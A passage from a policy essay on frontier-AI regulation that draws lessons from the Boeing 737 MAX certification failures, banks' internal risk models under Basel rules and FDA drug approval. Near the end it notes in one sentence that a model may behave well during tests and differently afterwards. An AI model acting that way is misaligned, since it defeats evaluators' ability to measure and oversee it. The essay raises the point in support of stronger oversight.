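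### MCAS and the 2016 redesign

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct for this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

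Part of Boeing's bias, in the model's terms, was a large financial reason to play down the software. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1m per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200m and nearly $400m.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing employees agreed in June 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They were concerned, according to the minutes of their meeting, that calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed to this plan, and the committee found no evidence that he told the agency about it.

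The FAA also lacked a test result. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its FAA representatives knew about it. None of them reported it to the agency, and no rule required them to.

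On 30 March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

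Boeing did not then reassess the system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. In 2015, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative again raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but colleagues discounted them and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

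Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. It had delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks (32%) in 2013, and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. The FAA was supposed to keep the riskiest items for itself, but it relied on Boeing's description to identify them.

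### The two crashes

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the tail control. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The same plane took off the next day with a different crew, and MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

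On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### How much of the blame belongs to delegation

The House committee blamed Boeing's design and management as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, and concluded that excessive delegation had eroded that oversight. Democratic staff wrote the report, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and on Boeing's own 2016 survey, in which 39% of the responding employees who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA knew of similar trouble by 2015, when it settled with Boeing after investigations found that employees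 who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General carried out its own review at the request of the transport secretary and members of Congress. AVweb reported that the review found Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. This was partly because the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing model. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that these failures led the agency to miss the flaws in 2015 and 2016.

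A company can comply with the process and still sell a dangerous aircraft. Several of the Boeing representatives' failures to pass on information broke no rule, because the regulator had let them approve the company's work without requiring them to share everything they knew about the risks.

The FAA also had problems that delegation does not explain. Its offices communicated poorly with one another, and its managers overruled their own specialists on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft. More engineers would not have helped if managers ignored them. Boeing's knowledge was also less complete than the model assumes. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten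 seconds to respond. The company already had all this information.

Supporters of delegation can point out that American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, with at least ten million flights a year. This record is good evidence that delegation can work for years in a mature industry with strict rules, but weaker evidence that it works for a new system inside an old design. The committee thought that the good record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

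### The 2020 law and the expert panel

Congress changed the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021) describes the act as bipartisan legislation that followed the committee's investigation. The law kept delegation but required the FAA to oversee more closely how pilots interact with aircraft systems and to train its own staff in that subject. It also ordered the review by outside experts.

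Another section required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. Boeing had opposed making these systems compulsory. In 2009 it told the FAA that companies would ideally adopt them voluntarily until they became best practice, "obviating the need for regulatory action". Boeing promised in its 2015 settlement to adopt one, and the FAA accepted its system in 2020, after the crashes. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA expected to finish the rule making the systems compulsory in June 2024.

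The law did not quickly solve the staffing problem. In February 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still had limited engineering resources and still did not thoroughly oversee the Boeing employees who approve designs, as Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported.

The expert panel published its report in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found a "disconnect" over safety between Boeing's senior managers and its workers (Koenig, 2024). The panel reviewed dozens of documents on the safety management system and thought Boeing had written them to satisfy the requirements. Many employees did not understand their part in the system. In 2022, product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonus.

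The panel thought that Boeing had made its FAA representatives more independent by separating their management from the design engineers and business units. But managers could still retaliate against them through salaries and the rankings used to choose whom to furlough. Experienced staff had also left or retired during the pandemic, so even Boeing had fewer of the experts whose knowledge is the reason for delegation.

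The panel's access was limited in ways familiar to outside evaluators of AI companies. Confidentiality agreements with Boeing and the FAA kept proprietary information out of the report and prevented panel members from using assistants. Some of the employees they interviewed said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

The panel made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA accepted all of them in September 2024 in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*. The agency said it was tracking each one, but Boeing kept its delegated role.

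### How far the parallel with AI holds

Boeing's representatives checked the aircraft against binding government standards, and the FAA could refuse to certify it. Frontier developers tested their models against thresholds they had chosen themselves, and CAISI could not refuse a release. In the model's terms, Boeing worked above a minimum standard, while the developers also set the minimum.

The 737 MAX case counts against the idea that AI developers wrote the rules because only they had the models and the experts. Boeing's employees did most of the checking because Boeing knew more about the plane than anyone in government, but that knowledge did not give Boeing the right to decide how safe an airliner must be. Companies did influence the rules, since a Boeing employee co-chaired the 2012 committee whose recommendations led the FAA to delegate more of the checking. But Boeing still needed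 the FAA's approval.

A defender could reply that aviation had decades of experience to base its standards on, while in 2023 nobody knew enough about AI to write any. The model gives this reply some support. When a regulator is very uncertain, letting even a fairly biased firm decide may be better than guessing. But the argument weakens as the regulator learns more, and UK AISI and CAISI had tested dozens of AI models by 2026. A government that halves its uncertainty should tolerate only half as much bias. Rapid progress could increase the uncertainty again with each new generation of AI models, so better access doesn't guarantee that the government will catch up.

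The 737 MAX also shows that a review means little if the company can later change the product without telling the reviewers. The FAA officials who approved the pilots' manual did not know about the more powerful version of MCAS. Similarly, ARC never tested the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released.

Binding rules also need a regulator to enforce them. The approved design of the 737 MAX included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. By August 2017 Boeing knew that the alert did not work on most of the aircraft, and one of its FAA representatives agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the first crash. The head of the FAA later confirmed that a working alert had been required, but as of September 2020 the House committee knew of no action by the agency to hold Boeing accountable.

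## Bank capital and drug approval: two ways to regulate firms that know more

Banks and drug companies know more about their own risks than the officials who regulate them. A bank has often dealt with its borrowers for years, and a drug company runs the trials of its own medicines. From the 1990s, bank regulators let large banks use their own estimates of risk to calculate how much capital they had to hold. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States, instead requires a company to submit its evidence and then reaches its own conclusion.

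### Letting banks measure their own risk

A bank's capital is mainly money that its shareholders have invested or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks usually find capital more expensive than borrowing, so they tend to want less of it than regulators do.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees on international standards, published its first capital rules in 1988. They gave each type of asset a risk weight between 0% and 100% and required capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. Ordinary loans to companies had a weight of 100%. Supervisors could check the calculation easily, but the rules treated a loan to a strong company like a loan to a weak one.

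In 1996 the Basel Committee let banks use their own models to estimate losses from trading shares, bonds and currencies. Each bank estimated the loss it should exceed only 1% of the time, and regulators multiplied this figure by at least three to set the capital the bank had to hold. They also compared the bank's daily estimates with its actual results. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate estimate two or three times. If losses exceeded it five times, the multiplier rose, and at ten times it reached four. Regulators could therefore check within a year whether a bank had understated its risk, and the penalty was set in advance.

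Basel II extended the use of internal models to ordinary loans in 2004. Once a supervisor has approved its models, a bank uses them to estimate how likely each borrower is to default within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula written by the Basel Committee turns these estimates into a risk weight.

A bank must hold capital equal to the size of the loan multiplied by its risk weight and by 8%. A loan of 100 requires capital of 4 at a risk weight of 50%, and 2.4 at a risk weight of 30%. With capital of 4, the bank could lend 100 at the higher weight or about 167 at the lower one.

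A small difference in the estimates can produce the gap between those weights. Under the Basel II formula for a typical company loan, a default probability of 0.25% gives a weight of about 50%, and 0.1% gives about 30%. A bank can cut the capital required for such loans by about 40% by reporting that one borrower in 1,000 will default each year instead of one in 400.

A supervisor would struggle to prove the lower estimate wrong. If a bank has 1,000 such loans and the true probability of default is 0.25% a year, it should expect 2.5 defaults a year. The lower estimate predicts one, and there is about a 29% chance that the bank will see one or none. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so several years with few defaults are weak evidence that the estimate is right. A trading model's forecasts can be compared with actual results 250 times a year, but testing a model of loan defaults may take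 a whole economic cycle.

Banks estimated how risky their loans were, but the public officials on the committee chose how much risk of failure to accept. They designed the formula so that a bank's capital should cover its loan losses in all but one year in 1,000. In their safety frameworks, AI developers both estimated the risk and chose how much of it to accept.

### Evidence that banks understated their risks

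Large loans often have several lenders, each of which reports its own estimate of the borrower's default probability. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used confidential American data to compare these estimates. Their sample covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by up to one percentage point, which is more than the sample's median estimate of 0.7%. That difference is enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%.

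To test whether banks with little capital were simply more optimistic than their rivals, Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's lasting characteristics, including its general attitude to risk. The pattern remained, and it was stronger for large loans, risky borrowers and private companies, where a bank gains more from a low estimate or has more discretion. They also looked at the interest rates that lead banks charged, which a bank's estimates should help explain if it sincerely believes them. Low-capital banks' estimates explained their rates less well than those of better-capitalised banks did. The published version of the study, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reached the same conclusions.

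Banks' risk estimates can differ for reasons other than bias. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found that nine large American banks gave very different default probabilities for the same loans, but only a few were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links the differences to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives. Plosser and Santos could not tell which bank was right about a loan either, because they measured each estimate against the median of the others.

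German data allowed a more direct test, because researchers could see which borrowers later defaulted. After Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, banks for a time had some loans under their own models and others under the traditional rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, compared the two groups. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the models had lower risk weights than loans under the traditional rules, but higher default and loss rates. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the models, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk.

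The financial crisis can't fully explain the result. It began soon after the change, so even a model built in good faith on data from good years would have been too optimistic. But as Plosser and Santos describe the German study, it compared loans from the same bank to the same firm, and the bank reported a lower default probability on loans where its own model set the capital. A recession would have affected both kinds of loan. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), the later version of the study, adds that banks with more to gain understated risk by more, and that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

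This evidence bears on what seems the strongest part of the expertise explanation, the claim that developers had to do the measuring. Banks had the best information about their borrowers and still produced biased measurements when a low figure saved them money. An AI developer has a similar reason to find that its model is below a threshold, since crossing it means paying for safeguards or delaying a release. It is harder to establish whether developers have acted on this incentive, because they mostly evaluate their own models and few rival estimates exist for comparison. A regulator could create some by asking several evaluators to assess the same model separately.

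### A floor under the models, and supervisors inside the banks

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much banks could gain from their models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Suppose a bank makes only loans like the one in the example, and the standard method gives them a weight of 100%. The bank must hold 5.8 of capital for every 100 it lends, whether its model gives a weight of 50% or 30%.

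The floor works much like the minimum standard in the simple model of delegation. Banks gain nothing by understating an estimate that is already low, and regulators can set the floor without knowing the borrowers. But a bank whose loans are safer than the floor assumes gets no benefit from the extra safety, which may tempt it to look for riskier loans.

The European Union has applied the floor since January 2025. It started at 50%, rose to 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans after that. The United States already had a stricter limit for its largest banks, which must calculate their capital requirement by both methods and meet the higher one. In 2023 American regulators proposed to stop banks from using internal models for lending and to apply the 72.5% floor to the remaining models, mainly for trading. Banks campaigned hard against the plan. The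 Federal Reserve said in September 2024 that regulators would rewrite it, so the floor did not start in July 2025 as proposed.

Regulators also station examiners inside the largest banks, which have no right to send them away. The examiners read internal reports, question staff and managers, check whether the bank keeps to its own limits and challenge the assumptions in its models. They can order the bank to correct a problem, and their agencies can lower its confidential rating or restrict its business.

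Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write in *An FDA for AI?* that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators on each bank every quarter. The staff figure is probably too high, because the official job category it appears to come from also includes examiners who work for private firms. Even a tenth as many would far outnumber the people who test frontier models for governments. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but METR's small team at Anthropic depends on the company's consent.

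A bank can leave problems unfixed even after on-site examiners find them. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. The supervisors had access to the bank and legal powers over it, but they were slow to use those powers.

### Checking a drug company's evidence

In American drug regulation, by contrast, a company cannot legally sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how the agency reviews products at each stage of their development.

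A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people and submits a plan for the trial. The company and the FDA agree in advance on the endpoints, which are the outcomes that will count as evidence of safety or benefit, such as the number of patients who die or have a heart attack within a year. Early trials usually have fewer than 100 participants and look at safety and dose. The last stage before approval can involve up to 3,000 volunteers and take one to four years.

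When the trials end, the company submits its results, including data on individual patients. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses, and inspectors can visit the company or the trial sites to compare the submission with the original records. The agency may then approve the drug, reject it or ask for more evidence. It keeps collecting reports of harm once the drug is on sale.

Later monitoring is necessary because even a large trial misses rare harms. If 1,500 volunteers take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500 at the usual 95% confidence level. A medicine with a million users could then harm 2,000 of them.

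The drug company still knows more than the FDA at the beginning, and it pays for and runs the trials. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. An FDA statistician who disagrees with a company's conclusion can recalculate it from the patients' records, whereas a bank supervisor who receives a default probability of 0.1% has to work out how the bank arrived at it.

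The agency's power to refuse approval also improves the evidence it receives. Companies run more tests because the agency normally demands stronger proof than they would need to convince themselves. Most of a company's future profits come from new drugs, so it also has a reason to keep the agency's trust. A former FDA chief counsel told the Ada Lovelace Institute that, since companies have to prove their case, "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology".

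That experience suggests that if developers needed UK AISI's approval for every release, they would have a strong reason to explain their models to it. This complicates the worry that they might cooperate less if its findings could delay a release, although they might well resent a regulator with that power.

The FDA is far from fully independent of industry knowledge. About a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest in a recent five-year period, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the agency regularly waived its rules on such conflicts because it needed the members' expertise. The consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while working for companies that sold opioids. The public can't fully check the FDA's judgement because the agency releases only a summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness.

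### Expertise and authority at the FDA

The FDA did not begin as an agency of experts that Congress then trusted with a veto. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal officials could act against mislabelled or contaminated drugs only once they were on sale. Vaccines were an exception, because a 1902 law had already created something like an approval system for them. Bills to extend the government's powers failed repeatedly in the 1930s.

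In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent it had not tested for safety. More than 100 people died. No law required a safety test, and officials could seize the product only because its name was misleading, as an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA's veto was still weak, because a company could start selling if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

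The agency's best-known success came under this weaker law. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries were giving to pregnant women. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the FDA, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. The FDA did not approve the drug for sale in those years. Worldwide, it caused deformities in an estimated 20,000 children and some 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths.

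Kelsey's role supports part of the expertise explanation, because a reviewer who knew little pharmacology might have let the application through. But she could see that the company's evidence was poor without knowing more about thalidomide than the company did, and the law let her act on that.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendment. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they needed the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The law also gave the FDA more control over human trials. But the agency had too few staff to evaluate the thousands of drugs that had reached the market since 1938 without proof that they worked, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to organise the review.

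Drug regulation also depended on science outside the FDA, because Congress could not have demanded good trials before researchers knew how to run them. Carpenter and Ezell write that the agency's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials, and that cancer researchers strongly influenced its use of trials in phases.

On balance, the FDA got its authority before it had most of its expertise. A little knowledge was enough to justify a limited power, and its staff then learned what to ask for next by reviewing applications. By the early 2020s the agency had about 18,000 employees and a budget of around $8bn. Britain did the opposite with AI, building up a staff of expert testers without giving them power over releases.

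### Fees and faster approvals

The FDA's growing workload led to long delays, and by the late 1980s people with AIDS were protesting that they would die before the agency approved new treatments. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for drug reviews. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. Within about a decade, a typical review took roughly half as long.

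Such fees now fund about half of the FDA's total budget. Critics fear that an agency will hesitate to offend the companies that pay its staff. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, so companies can regularly ask for quicker reviews. A deadline may also push a reviewer to approve a doubtful drug.

The Ada Lovelace Institute writes that overseers find more problems when they depend less on industry for money and expertise. The research it cites is about financial auditors, so it is only indirect evidence on the FDA. The institute still recommends compulsory industry fees to keep an AI regulator well funded and independent. The two positions are consistent if the law fixes the fee, because a company then can't withhold the money after an unwelcome decision. By contrast, when Anthropic chooses and pays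 its own evaluator, it can decline to rehire it.

Another reform from 1992, accelerated approval, lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that should predict an outcome patients care about, such as length of life. Patients get promising drugs sooner, but the prediction may be wrong. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it reduced protein deposits in the brain. None of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the main trial was good evidence of a benefit to patients. The manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024.

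Approving a drug early makes sense only if somebody checks the prediction later, and companies have often been slow to do so. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, by fast or ordinary routes. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies (31%). Once a drug is on the market, its maker has little to gain from a trial that might lead to its withdrawal. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

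Many AI evaluations are also surrogates. A developer can't test whether its model would help a terrorist to cause a pandemic, so it scores answers to virology questions or a written plan instead. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to doubt how well these scores predict the help a model would give in practice. Doctors can eventually compare tumour size with survival in thousands of patients, but AI evaluators have no record of attacks to compare their scores with.

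### The case for an FDA for AI

In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing that his first priority was a safety review like the FDA's before companies released AI widely. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also supported FDA-style oversight.

The Ada Lovelace Institute defended the idea in more detail, drawing on interviews with 20 experts and a review of research. It compared large AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and concluded that the models were at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. It recommended that developers obtain approval before releasing such a model, prove that it is safe and submit to outside audits, and that regulators have strong powers to investigate.

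The institute wanted an AI regulator to have at least as much money as regulators in comparable fields. At the time, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140m and more than 1,000 staff, and Britain's nuclear regulator had about £90m and 700 staff. Both had far more staff than UK AISI later did, though AISI's job is narrower.

Approval is also expensive for the companies. A series of clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large firms and can reduce competition. That is a serious objection to licensing every AI product, but less so for frontier models, which only a few very rich companies can afford to train.

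### What AI evaluations lack

Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more cautious. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's power to stop the product, and ask what makes this possible for drugs. The table lists the main conditions they describe.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | The same molecule in the trial and the pharmacy | Developers and users can alter a model after its tests |
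| Known companies | Drug makers register with the regulator | The leading developers are known, but smaller ones may modify their models |
| Known harms | Decades of data on problems such as liver damage | Some dangers are unfamiliar, and nobody can give them reliable probabilities |
| Visible testing | Hospitals, funders and officials all know about a trial | Developers can test in private and document the work poorly |
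| Control before release | A failed drug can usually stay on the shelf | Someone can steal a model, or it can do harm during internal use |

Carpenter and Ezell consider two obstacles the most serious. One is enforcing the rules on testing and release. The other is that AI evaluators have no well-established indicators of catastrophe, whereas drug regulators work with large samples and well-defined risks.

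The first obstacle has shrunk in some places since they wrote. The European Commission can now demand access to models and have them recalled, and training a frontier model still takes large data centres that are difficult to hide. A developer could move to a country with weaker rules, but the history of drug regulation offers some reassurance. Europe once had looser drug standards than the United States, and it moved towards the American approach instead of leading the United States to lower its standards.

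The second obstacle remains that AI developers and governments have mostly not agreed on what result would show that a model is too dangerous, whereas drug companies and the FDA agree on endpoints before a trial. Anthropic, for example, designed its own staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator that had to approve the design beforehand could have objected to the weaknesses that METR found only afterwards.

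Regulators and developers could close part of this gap by agreement, without new science. Before anyone trains a model, they could decide how large an increase in the share of novices who complete certain laboratory tasks would call for stronger safeguards. The FDA often starts with a broad requirement and makes it more specific as it learns from companies' early evidence.

Other parts of drug approval are harder to adapt to AI. A drug trial can take years because the molecule stays the same, but a developer may replace a model before a trial of that length is half finished. Agreed endpoints also cover only the dangers people have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a molecule, a model may also learn to behave well during tests and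 differently afterwards.

For reasons like these, the AI Now Institute (2024) thinks the FDA's approach translates best to particular uses of AI, such as a diagnostic tool, where a tester can say what "safe" and "effective" mean. For the general model underneath, it suggests that financial regulation, which also addresses risks to a whole system, may be a better guide. The suggestion has some force, but the experience with banks' internal models is a warning against letting a company's own estimates set its obligations. Resident examiners and a minimum requirement set by regulators would be better precedents.

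Regulators could also borrow from several industries. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. One of their options is a new institute in the Commerce Department that would inspect developers, try to break into their systems and have the power to suspend their operations. They expect this option to give the strongest protection and burden companies the most. Their proposal is about securing models against theft and misuse, and officials can write requirements for that more easily than for a model's unknown abilities.

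The more an inspector has to trust the company, the less the inspector can conclude. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of current practice and consider the top two not yet feasible. By that measure, outsiders examining AI in early 2026 were closer to the bank supervisor with a default probability than to the FDA statistician with the patients' records.

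Approval regulation for frontier AI has cautious supporters, including Carpenter and Ezell. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering it, but lists several steps governments should take first. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug approval took most of a century to develop, and suggest that lighter duties to register models and report incidents could help regulators learn what a stricter system would need. They also see a danger in waiting, because some harms from AI could be too severe to recover from. The FDA gained its main powers after the Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters, and the Ada Lovelace Institute urges governments not to wait for a similar disaster before regulating AI.
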